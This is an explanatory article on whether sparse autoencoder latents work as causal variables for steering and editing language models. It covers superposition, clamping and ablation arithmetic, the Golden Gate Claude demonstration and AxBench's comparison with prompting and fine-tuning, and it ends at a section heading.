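# Whether sparse autoencoder latents are reliable causal variables for steering and editing language models

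## What a sparse autoencoder is, and what would make a latent a causal variable

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the long vectors of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. Nobody can read these vectors directly. The SAE rewrites each one as a sum of a few items, called latents, from a large fixed set. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script, legal terms or the apostrophe. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

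People also try to use latents to change what a model does. If a latent represents Arabic script, raising its value should make the model write Arabic script, and setting it to zero should make the model worse at writing it. This sometimes works, but it is much less clear when it works, whether a method that needs less compute would have the same effect, and whether the latent is part of the model's own computation or merely changes the output when someone intervenes on it.

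### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has a vector called its activation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still popular for this research, the vector has 768 entries. Most SAE studies work on the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. This sum carries the results of earlier layers to later ones, so editing it can affect everything computed afterward.

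A single entry of an activation vector rarely means anything by itself. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect individual entries to be meaningful, because one could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it without changing what the model computes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) therefore looks for concepts in directions rather than entries. In this account, features are variables that the model computes and uses, and each has its own direction. An activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength.

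A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 directions that are all at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that the model stores them along directions that are not all at right angles. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy network that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

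Features interfere with each other when a layer represents more of them than it has dimensions. If five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a push of one unit along one feature also registers as 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on each of the other two. Interference is much weaker in large spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, but some overlap remains. In the toy setting of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a layer of width m can represent up to m features without overlap, and beyond that number their vectors have to overlap. Pushing along a feature's direction would therefore move some other features a little, even if that direction were known perfectly.

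It is uncertain how far this carries over to real models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged when they studied toy networks. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that there is no satisfying formal definition of a feature. The separate word "latent" therefore refers to what the SAE has learned, without assuming that the model has a matching feature.

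### How the autoencoder works

If activations really are sums of a few directions out of many, one can try to recover the directions from the activations alone. An SAE does this with an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $z$ is a much longer vector whose entries are nearly all zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $d_j$ of latent $j$, and the columns together form the dictionary. The reconstruction is therefore $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$, where each active latent adds its direction scaled by its value. The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error.

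Training adjusts the weights, typically over billions of activations, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The obvious choice for $S$ is a plain count of the active latents. Averaged over tokens, this count is L0, the usual measure of how sparse an SAE is. But a count changes in jumps and gives training no slope to follow, so the early SAEs used the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' values. L1 penalises large values as well as numerous ones, and as a result these SAEs understate how strongly a latent is present. Three designs recur in the literature:

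- A ReLU SAE sets negative encoder outputs to zero and trains with the L1 penalty.
- A TopK SAE, the design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, favour, keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs on each token and zeroes the rest, which makes a penalty unnecessary.
- A JumpReLU SAE, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a threshold for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged and zeroes those below. It trains on the count itself, with an approximate gradient near the threshold.

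A latent's value has no natural unit. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that doubling a decoder direction and halving the latent's value gives the same reconstruction. Setting a latent to 5 in one dictionary may therefore change the model's activations far more than setting one to 5 in another, unless both dictionaries fix the length of their directions.

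More seriously, the loss does not measure how the model goes on to use the activation. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that an SAE could in theory learn structure in the training text that has no bearing on how the network functions. They also saw an advantage in this, because effects on the output are not used in training and so can serve as an independent check. A low loss does not remove this concern. Gao and colleagues observe that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent at a time and still explain nothing. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained and compared more than 200 SAEs in *SAEBench* and found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on practical tests.

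SAEs for language models became prominent in the autumn of 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reported results on two small Pythia models in September, and Bricken's group at Anthropic published its study of a one-layer transformer in October. Both studies drew on sparse dictionary learning, a technique from the 1990s, and on the superposition hypothesis. By June 2024, Gao's group at OpenAI had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

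### Labels and public dictionaries

Training doesn't label latents, so researchers collect passages on which a latent is active and ask a language model what they have in common. To test the resulting label, they give a language model only the label and have it predict where the latent will be active in other passages. Cunningham and colleagues scored labels by the correlation between predicted and actual values, and the scores were uneven among the first five latents in one of their dictionaries. The label about the letter W scored 0.55, the one about parts of personal names scored 0.33, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, below the zero expected from random guessing. SAEBench instead mixes activating passages with random ones and measures how accurately a language model can use the label to tell them apart.

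A label can score well and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well because the scoring method mostly rewarded covering the active cases and hardly penalized false positives. Sharkey and colleagues add that people can find plausible descriptions even for arbitrary directions in activation space, and that a description based on top examples is correlational. Such a description covers the text that activates the latent, not the latent's effect on the output.

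Training an SAE for every layer of a model is expensive, so most studies take theirs from a public suite. The sizes that *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses are typical:

| Suite | Model | Entries in the activation | Latents per layer | Latents per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 SAEs | GPT-2 small | 768 | 32,000 | 43 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16,000 | 7 |
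| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32,000 | 8 |

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is the suite that appears most often. Its JumpReLU SAEs have dictionaries of up to a million latents. Each layer has SAEs at several levels of sparsity, and researchers usually take the one whose L0 is closest to 100. One such SAE per layer, with the small dictionaries, gives 425,984 latents across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). The successor suite, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The same team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs.

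### Tracking, control and use

Researchers freely describe latents in causal terms. Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduce SAEs as a way of finding "causally relevant" directions. According to *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), steering studies, which change a model's activations as it runs, show that sparse directions can sometimes be used to control its output. Other researchers treat latents as the features a model computes with. These descriptions involve three different claims: that a latent tracks a concept, that changing it changes the model's behaviour, and that the unmodified model uses it.

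A house with central heating has an example of each. The thermometer in the hall tracks the temperature, but pushing its needle up doesn't warm the house. Flipping the override switch on the boiler does heat the house, but the boiler normally runs without anyone using the switch. In normal operation, the boiler responds to the sensor in the thermostat.

Bricken and colleagues tested all three claims on a latent for Arabic script. To test whether the latent tracks the script, they measured how often the two occurred together. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98 per cent of those on which its value exceeded 5. To test whether changing the latent changes behaviour, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and clamped the latent (held it at a chosen value), using the highest value they had observed.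 The model then produced Arabic script instead of continuing to count. To test whether the model uses the latent, they ablated it on real Arabic text by subtracting its contribution, and the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse.

This kind of ablation comes closest to the unmodified model, because it removes something the model computed itself, on text where it ought to matter. The case was favourable, though, because a one-layer model has almost no computation between the latent and the output, and the researchers say they picked latents that were easy to analyse.

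A successful intervention need not reveal how the model works. Lamsiyah and colleagues show this with a small example based on a 2024 argument by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose an activation has three entries and the output is the sum of the second and third. On input A the activation is (2, 0, 1), and on input B it is (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the third entry accounts for the whole difference. The first entry differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second could change the output but is zero on both inputs.

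Setting B's component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ to A's value, $2/\sqrt{2} = \sqrt{2}$, changes B's activation to (1, 1, 0) and its output to 1. B now gives A's answer, as it would if this direction carried the model's decision, but the third entry, which does carry the decision, has not changed. The edit has instead moved information from an entry that does not affect the output into one that was inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest only that a test on the output cannot rule out this kind of failure, not that trained latents usually fail this way. Testing the components of the direction separately would rule it out.

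Ablation can also wrongly suggest that a model doesn't use a latent. If the model computes the same thing along two routes, ablating a latent on one of them changes little. Evidence that the model uses a latent is stronger when the edit sets it to values that occur naturally, leaves the reconstruction error in place, and comes with checks on other routes.

The evidence required depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a chatbot to answer in French only needs a latent that controls the output language. But finding out whether a model relies on a patient's ethnicity when it suggests a diagnosis requires evidence that the model uses the latent, since one that only tracks ethnicity would be misleading.

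### Five conditions for a causal variable

For steering and editing, a causal variable is something one can set to a chosen value to produce a predictable change in one thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) rightly argues that a causal claim requires an intervention, because activation patterns alone cannot support one. But showing that an intervention had an effect is not much stronger evidence, because almost any large push on an activation changes the output. The later layers read the whole residual stream, and a long enough vector in any direction will swamp the rest of it. Five conditions distinguish a causal variable from something that merely has an effect, and a latent can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

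For a latent to count as a causal variable, changing it must have the effect its label predicts. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a latent that responded to apostrophes, the model's prediction of "s" as the next token fell more than that of any other token, as expected if the model uses the latent to complete possessives and words like "let's". The prediction should come before the experiment, because it is easy to find an explanation for a list of affected tokens afterwards.

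It also has to hold across contexts, not only on the prompts that led someone to pick the latent. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalyse, amplifying a circuit of sentiment latents in Gemma 2 2B raised a classification score from 45.3 to 82.5 with one prompt template, but only from 86.4 to 89.4 with another. The second gain may be smaller only because the score started higher, and the experiment does not rule this out. A latent can meet this requirement while promoting different words in different prompts. For example, a latent that helps a model copy a word from earlier in the prompt will favour a different word each time, but the copying should stay constant.

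Isolation is the degree to which an edit leaves everything but its target unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of making a model place Paris in Japan while it still names French as the language people speak there. Interference between overlapping directions reduces isolation, and a larger push makes it worse, so an edit that appears to change only its target at low strength may change other things at higher strength.

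Completeness is how much of the model's use of a concept the edited latents carry. The sparsity penalty reduces it. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with one latent for pigs and one for mammals needs both to be active on the word "pig". If the second latent instead comes to mean "mammals except pigs", only one needs to be active and the loss goes down. Researchers call this absorption. It can leave a latent for words that start with S active on 95 per cent of such words and inactive on an arbitrary 5 per cent. Even the Arabic-script latent had gaps, for instance at the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent was active instead. Incompleteness matters most when the aim is to remove a concept. Turning up one latent may be enough to produce a behaviour, but removing a concept by ablation requires finding every latent that carries it, which is why SAEBench measures completeness by setting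 latents to zero.

Last, the latent has to outperform suitable controls, and which controls are suitable depends on the claim. If a random direction of the same length has the same effect, the latent's label doesn't explain that effect. The latent can also be compared with the simplest competing method, such as a difference-in-means direction, which is the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it. A latent that only matches this direction may still be a good causal variable, but the SAE wasn't needed to get the effect. Sharkey and colleagues regard fair comparison with other methods, on real tasks that aren't cherry-picked, as the highest standard for an interpretability tool, and in early 2025 they found that researchers seldom attempted it.

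## The arithmetic of changing a latent

Every common way of editing a latent adds some multiple of its decoder direction to the model's activation. The methods differ in how large that multiple is on each token, and much of what an experiment can show depends on this.

### One edit, step by step

Suppose someone wants to hold latent $f$ at the value $\alpha$ while a model answers a question. The model runs as usual up to the SAE's layer, where each token has an activation $x$. Then:

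1. The encoder computes the latent values $z$, and the decoder computes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from them.
2. The program stores the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. It replaces $z_f$ with $\alpha$ and leaves the other latents' values alone.
4. The decoder turns the edited values into a new reconstruction, and the program adds $e$ back.
5. The result, $x'$, takes the place of $x$, and the remaining layers run on it.

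*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this procedure on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used it on Gemma 2 9B. Both papers applied the clamp at every token, including each new token the model generates.

The activations before and after the edit are

$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j + e, \qquad x' = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j \neq f} z_j d_j + \alpha d_f + e$$

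Subtracting one from the other cancels the bias, the error and every latent except $f$:

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f$$

Editing a latent moves the activation along its decoder direction and requires only that direction and the latent's current value, $z_f$, from the SAE. With a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, computing $z_f$ takes one row of the encoder. With a TopK SAE, it takes the whole encoder, because whether a latent is among the $k$ largest depends on all the others.

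Moving along one decoder direction can change other latents too. Encoding $x'$ again would show that the edit shifted the input to each latent $j$ by $(\alpha - z_f)$ times the dot product of that latent's encoder weights with $d_f$. This shift could switch some unedited latents on or off. The model's later layers don't use the SAE's encoder, but their weights can also have nonzero dot products with $d_f$. In a long answer, the edit also affects later words through the text, because each word it changes becomes part of the input for the next one.

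### What stays in the error

Suppose an SAE has no bias and two latents, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the activation $x = (3, 4)$, let the latents have values 2 and 3.5. The reconstruction is (2, 3.5), and the error, which is the part of the activation that the SAE misses, is (1, 0.5).

Clamping the first latent to 10 changes the reconstruction to (10, 3.5), and adding the error gives (11, 4). The formula gives the same result, because it moves (3, 4) by 10 − 2 = 8 units along (1, 0). Ablating the first latent gives (1, 4) with the error added and (0, 3.5) without it.

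Neither ablation removes the whole target component while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Keeping the error leaves a third of the original component along the ablated direction, because the SAE gave the latent a value of 2 when the activation contained 3 units of its direction. SAEs with an L1 penalty are prone to this because they understate latent values. Dropping the error removes the whole component but also lowers the second coordinate from 4 to 3.5, although the second latent was not edited.

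Removing everything along $d_f$ instead would give (0, 4). This works here because the two directions are at right angles. When directions overlap, it also removes whatever other latents contribute along $d_f$.

Researchers usually keep the error because dropping it can damage the model before they've edited anything. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues measured this in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Unmodified, it completed 68 per cent of its simulated tasks. When they replaced the activation at layer 16 with the SAE's reconstruction, it completed none, although the SAE captured 99.9 per cent of the variance. A second robot model, π0.5, still completed at least 95 per cent of its tasks when they made the same replacement at each layer they tried.

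A null edit, which clamps a latent to the value it already has, separates the effect of changing the latent from the effect of the reconstruction. If the reconstruction error is kept, the null edit returns exactly $x$. If the error is dropped, it returns $\hat{x}$, and any change in the model's output is due to the reconstruction. However, keeping the error may leave a concept only partly removed, because the error may contain some of it.

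### Clamping, adding, scaling and ablating

Suppose a latent has the values 0, 2 and 10 on three tokens, so its mean is 4. Five common edits change it as follows:

| Edit | Vector added to the activation | Values after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 10 | $(10 - z_f)\,d_f$ | 10, 10, 10 |
| Add 10 | $10\,d_f$ | 10, 12, 20 |
| Scale by 2 | $z_f\,d_f$ | 0, 4, 20 |
| Zero ablation | $-z_f\,d_f$ | 0, 0, 0 |
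| Mean ablation | $(4 - z_f)\,d_f$ | 4, 4, 4 |

Zero ablation is the same as clamping to 0 or scaling by 0, and mean ablation is clamping to the mean. On a token where the latent is inactive, clamping to 10 and adding 10 also have the same effect. They differ where the text already contains the concept. Clamping erases the differences between tokens, so this latent no longer carries information about where the concept occurred. Adding preserves those differences but raises the latent to 20 on the third token, where it was already strong. Clamping can even weaken a concept, as clamping this latent to 5 would halve it on that token.

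*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction instead of clamping the latent, so latents can be treated like steering directions that have no encoder. An edit can also be confined to one position. Conmy and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, steered GPT-2 XL towards angry text by adding an anger latent's direction only at the word "think" in the prompt "I think you're".

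Scaling a latent has no effect on tokens where it is inactive, so the method is poorly suited to introducing a concept but useful for studying a latent where the model has already activated it. Jin and colleagues scaled single latents in π0.5 while a simulated robot arm moved a bowl. Multiplying one latent by 1.5 raised the average height of the lift by 6.1 centimetres, and the robot still succeeded in all 30 trials. Scaling another latent in a different task added 7.2 centimetres, and the robot succeeded in all 20 trials. The researchers had picked the first latent at random and the second for its activity around key moments in the movement, so the results are better evidence of how much behaviour can be adjusted than of how well their method of choosing latents works.

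The choice between zero and mean ablation matters little for a latent that is active on one token in a thousand, because its mean is close to zero. It matters for a latent that is active on most tokens, because zeroing it produces an activation that the later layers seldom receive, and that alone may make the output worse. Mean ablation removes the latent's variation but keeps its average level, so it is the better test of whether the model uses what the latent tracks.

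### Choosing the strength

Since latent values have no natural unit, researchers usually express the strength of an edit as a multiple of the largest value the latent takes on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues typically tried multiples between −10 and 10. An encoder with a ReLU never produces a negative value, but researchers can still clamp a latent to one, which pushes the activation the opposite way along $d_f$. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent associated with assistants in dialogue to −2 times its maximum, Claude answered questions more like a human and less like an AI assistant.

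The best multiple has to be found by trial and error. For each concept, Wu and colleagues generated answers to 10 instructions at 14 strengths. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. They picked the best strength on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 clamp values from 100 to 575 for each latent, with 20 answers at each, and likewise scored the chosen value on answers not used to choose it. If the same answers were used for both choosing and scoring, reporting the best of 20 strengths would make any latent look better than it is.

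Larger multiples strengthen the effect up to a point and then degrade the text. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* gives an example with a latent related to gender bias. Without steering, the model's text used both "he" and "she". At a strength of 5 it discussed gender in nursing, and at 12 it drifted to the shortage of men in elementary teaching. Templeton and colleagues found that at around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

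Part of the reason lies in how a model turns scores into probabilities. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed difference-in-means steering in a simplified model whose output scores are a linear function of the activation. In such a model, adding $\alpha$ times a direction raises the score of each token $t$ by $\alpha m_t$, where $m_t$ is a fixed push, and the token's probability becomes

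$$p_\alpha(t) = \frac{p_0(t)\, e^{\alpha m_t}}{\sum_u p_0(u)\, e^{\alpha m_u}}$$

A token gains probability only while its push exceeds the probability-weighted average push, which rises as the strength $\alpha$ grows. Suppose the candidate next words are "Golden", "bridge" and "the", with pushes of 2, 1 and 0 and starting probabilities of 1, 9 and 90 per cent. At $\alpha = 2.25$ the probabilities are 34, 32 and 34 per cent. At $\alpha = 5$ they are 94, 6 and 0.4 per cent. "Bridge" rises and then falls, even though its push is positive, because the average push has risen above 1.

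Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in their setting nearly all tokens follow this rise and fall, and that words outside the target concept peak earlier than words in it. This leaves a range of strengths in which the concept is prominent and the text still has some variety. Their proof treats a concept as a fixed set of words, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, but experiments on eleven language models matched its predictions.

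A second reason is that models such as Gemma and Llama rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it, so a long enough push swamps the rest of the activation. In the two-latent example, scaling (3, 4) to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). After the clamp to 10, the activation is (11, 4), which rescales to (0.94, 0.34). The edit did not change the second coordinate, but the next layer receives it at less than half its former strength. A clamp to 100 would reduce it to 0.04.

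No single strength works everywhere. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) covers 150 concepts and 50 prompts on three small models, excluding cases where the unsteered answer already showed the concept. The range of strengths that worked varied substantially with the concept, prompt, steering method and model. This range can also be narrow. When Jin and colleagues gradually suppressed latents in π0.5, the robot's success rate fell from near normal to near zero over a small band of strengths. The theory predicts some of this variation, since the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the preceding text. A fixed strength is therefore a compromise between prompts, and a latent that fails at one strength may work at another.

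### Values the model never reaches

Templeton and colleagues report that they typically had to set latents to values outside the range observed on ordinary text to get interesting results. This matters when the aim is to learn how the unmodified model works.

As a latent's value is increased, its interference with other latents grows in proportion. Suppose two latents have similar maximum values and their directions overlap by 0.1. At its natural maximum, the first latent adds a tenth of the second's maximum along the second's direction, which may well have no effect on later layers. At ten times its maximum, it adds the second's full maximum. The output may then change because of the second latent's concept, or because of the combined effect of dozens of small overlaps, but the experimenter would still attribute the change to the first latent. The later layers were also not trained on such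 activations, so their response to a value of 50 need not be a larger version of their response to 5.

Templeton and colleagues suspect that they needed such large values because they changed one latent at a time. In ordinary text, a latent is active alongside others with related meanings, so a latent changed alone may need extra strength to make up for their absence. This is plausible, and if it's right, the need for large values doesn't count against the latent's label. But an activation with one latent at ten times its maximum and the related latents inactive is unlike anything the model produces when it processes the concept.

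Jørgensen and Hansen call latent steering "controlled damage", which makes it less useful in products. They still value it for research because they think a successful edit confirms that a latent's label is correct. That is fair for a label that describes the effect of turning the latent up, but the edit doesn't show what the latent does at its ordinary values, which could be different.

Keeping the reconstruction error isolates the effect of the edit but doesn't ensure that the edited activation is a natural one, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out. If setting a latent to a value it takes on real text about bridges makes the model even slightly more likely to mention bridges, that is better evidence about how the model works than a dramatic change from setting the latent to ten times its maximum.

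### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

The best-known edit of this kind comes from Templeton and colleagues' May 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The method had been applied to a one-layer transformer in 2023, but it was unclear whether it would work on a model that people used. The team trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. The largest had about 34 million latents, of which about 65 per cent were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The SAEs explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so the reconstruction error, which the team kept, may have contained a sizeable part of each activation.

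One latent in the largest dictionary had its highest values almost exclusively on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to the bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE's training data contained no images. The team clamped the latent to 10 times its maximum on every token. When asked about itself, Claude then said it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

Anthropic put a version of the steered model online for 24 hours that week. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would suggest spending ten dollars on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison reports that he asked the model to name a pet pelican and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

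The announcement describes the edit as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. This describes the arithmetic accurately, since the clamp moves the activation along one direction at one layer. But the bridge turned up in answers about money and pelicans, which shows that an edit confined to one direction can still affect unrelated outputs.

The demonstration showed that an SAE could find a direction in a large commercial model that changes the output in the way its label describes, even though nobody had specified the concept in advance. This was a real test of the label's predictive value, because the team had based the label on text that activated the latent and then checked it on prompts where the latent was inactive.

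The experiment was much weaker evidence that Claude normally uses this latent to process information about the bridge. It set the latent to ten times the highest value the team had observed, and the team had chosen the latent partly because its meaning was easy to state. Clamping a different latent, for transport infrastructure, to five times its maximum also made Claude mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, so mentioning a bridge wasn't a very specific result. Anthropic's follow-up, *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), describes the original steering experiments as qualitative.

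*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the time when this latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, and that the label fits only the high values. Templeton and colleagues had themselves found weaker values on other bridges and tourist attractions. Clamping to ten times the maximum tests the label at the high end, where it fits best, and doesn't show what the latent does at its usual low values.

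The same study includes a less famous experiment that stays closer to the model's ordinary workings because it used ablation. The researchers gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and ablated each active latent in turn. The five latents with the most effect on the answer "Sacramento" had labels for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When they instead prompted Claude for his team's biggest rival, the Bryant and Lakers latents still affected the answer but the California latent had little effect, as expected if Claude works out the state only when it needs to. The researchers describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the same method found mostly latents tied to the wording of the input or the output.

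## Steering with latents compared with prompting, fine-tuning and simple directions

The Golden Gate experiment showed that clamping a latent could change a model's output, but nobody compared clamping with other methods. A prompt telling Claude to keep mentioning the bridge might have worked just as well, and so might a direction computed from a few dozen sentences about bridges. There was no benchmark for comparing such methods directly until January 2025, when Wu and colleagues released AxBench and reported that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. In most later comparisons, prompting has also outperformed latents. Whether simple directions do too depends on the task and on how the researchers choose the latent.

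### How AxBench works

Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from the labels that the website Neuronpedia publishes for Gemma Scope latents, so every concept came with a latent that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, some with the concept and some without, for the methods that need them. The researchers tested edits on the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2, at layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model.

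In the steering test, the model has to follow an ordinary instruction and also work a concept, usually an unrelated one, into its answer. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which the instruction asks for some of the minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire* and the concept is "terms related to online gambling and casinos".

The score is the harmonic mean of the language-model judge's 0-to-2 ratings for the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$):

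$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so an answer that talks about casinos but leaves out the houses gets the same score as one that never mentions casinos.

The latent's decoder direction competed with these methods, among others:

- For prompting, a language model writes a prompt that asks for the concept, and the researchers put it in front of the instruction.
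- Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights until it imitates example answers that contain the concept. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains only a few small matrices that add to the existing weights.
- LoReFT leaves the weights alone and learns an edit to the activations within a small subspace.
- ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced along with the benchmark, learns a single direction per concept and trains it to detect the concept and to steer towards it at the same time.
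- Difference-in-means takes its two averages from the training examples.
- A linear probe is a classifier that separates activations with the concept from those without, and its weights double as a steering direction.
- PCA (principal component analysis) takes the direction along which activations with the concept vary most.
- A supervised steering vector is an added vector that training adjusts to make the example answers more likely.

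### Most latents scored zero

The table shows averages over the four layers. AxBench separately tests detection, the ability to tell passages that contain the concept from passages that don't.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Win rate against SAE latent | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 89.0% | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 82.5% | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 81.8% | 0.938 |
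| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 58.7% | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, matched by label | 0.165 | 50.0% | 0.695 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 48.8% | 0.917 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 43.1% | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 43.0% | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 34.3% | 0.912 |

Full fine-tuning scored 0.676, but the researchers ran it only on the smaller model and on 20 concepts.

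Prompting scored five times as high as the latents. The latents beat the linear probe, PCA and the supervised steering vector, even though those three methods learned from examples of the concept and the latents did not. Difference-in-means outscored the latents mainly at the earlier layer of each model, with 0.297 against 0.177 in the 2B model and 0.322 against 0.191 in the 9B model. At the later layers the gap was small, with 0.178 against 0.151 in the 2B model and 0.158 against 0.140 in the 9B model.

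A win rate is the share of concepts on which a method outscores the SAE latent, with a tie counting as half a win. (The paper's discussion gives 88.0 per cent for ReFT-r1 and 61.6 per cent for difference-in-means, but its results table gives 81.8 and 58.7.) The win rates also imply that the SAE latent scored zero on about 64 per cent of concepts at layer 20 of the 2B model. The supervised steering vector averaged 0.001 there, so it must have scored zero on nearly every concept and could at best tie on those. Its win rate of 32 per cent must therefore have come almost entirely from ties at zero, each counted as half a win.

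So for nearly two thirds of the concepts at that layer, none of the five test answers combined the concept with fluent text that addressed the instruction. The average of 0.151 there comes from the other concepts. The choice of latent is therefore very important, because a typical latent in this test produced no usable answers rather than steering weakly.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

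The detection column reports AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random passage with the concept higher than a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Latents matched by label reached only 0.695, which means many labels described their latents badly. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to find the latent that best detected each concept, the figure rose to 0.917. This is close to the result for difference-in-means, but also to the 0.914 they got from a classifier that only looks at which words a passage contains.

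The better detectors scored 0.157 at steering, slightly below the 0.165 of the latents matched by label. The contrast was starker for the linear probe, which was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering.

A direction that detects a concept well can be a poor one to steer with, because some of its weights may serve only to cancel noise. Suppose the first entry of an activation is the concept plus some noise and the second entry is the same noise alone. The best classifier subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). Steering along (1, −1) also pushes down the second entry, which doesn't depend on the concept. Difference-in-means gives (1, 0), because the noise averages out. For a similar reason, Jørgensen and Hansen regard an SAE latent's decoder direction as the more natural one to steer with, since the encoder's weights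 serve to detect the latent and may not represent the concept cleanly.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the SAE result, because steering used decoder directions for both sets of latents. The remaining possibility is that some latents respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on the output. A detection test can't distinguish these from latents that affect what the model writes.

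### Whether the test was fair to latents

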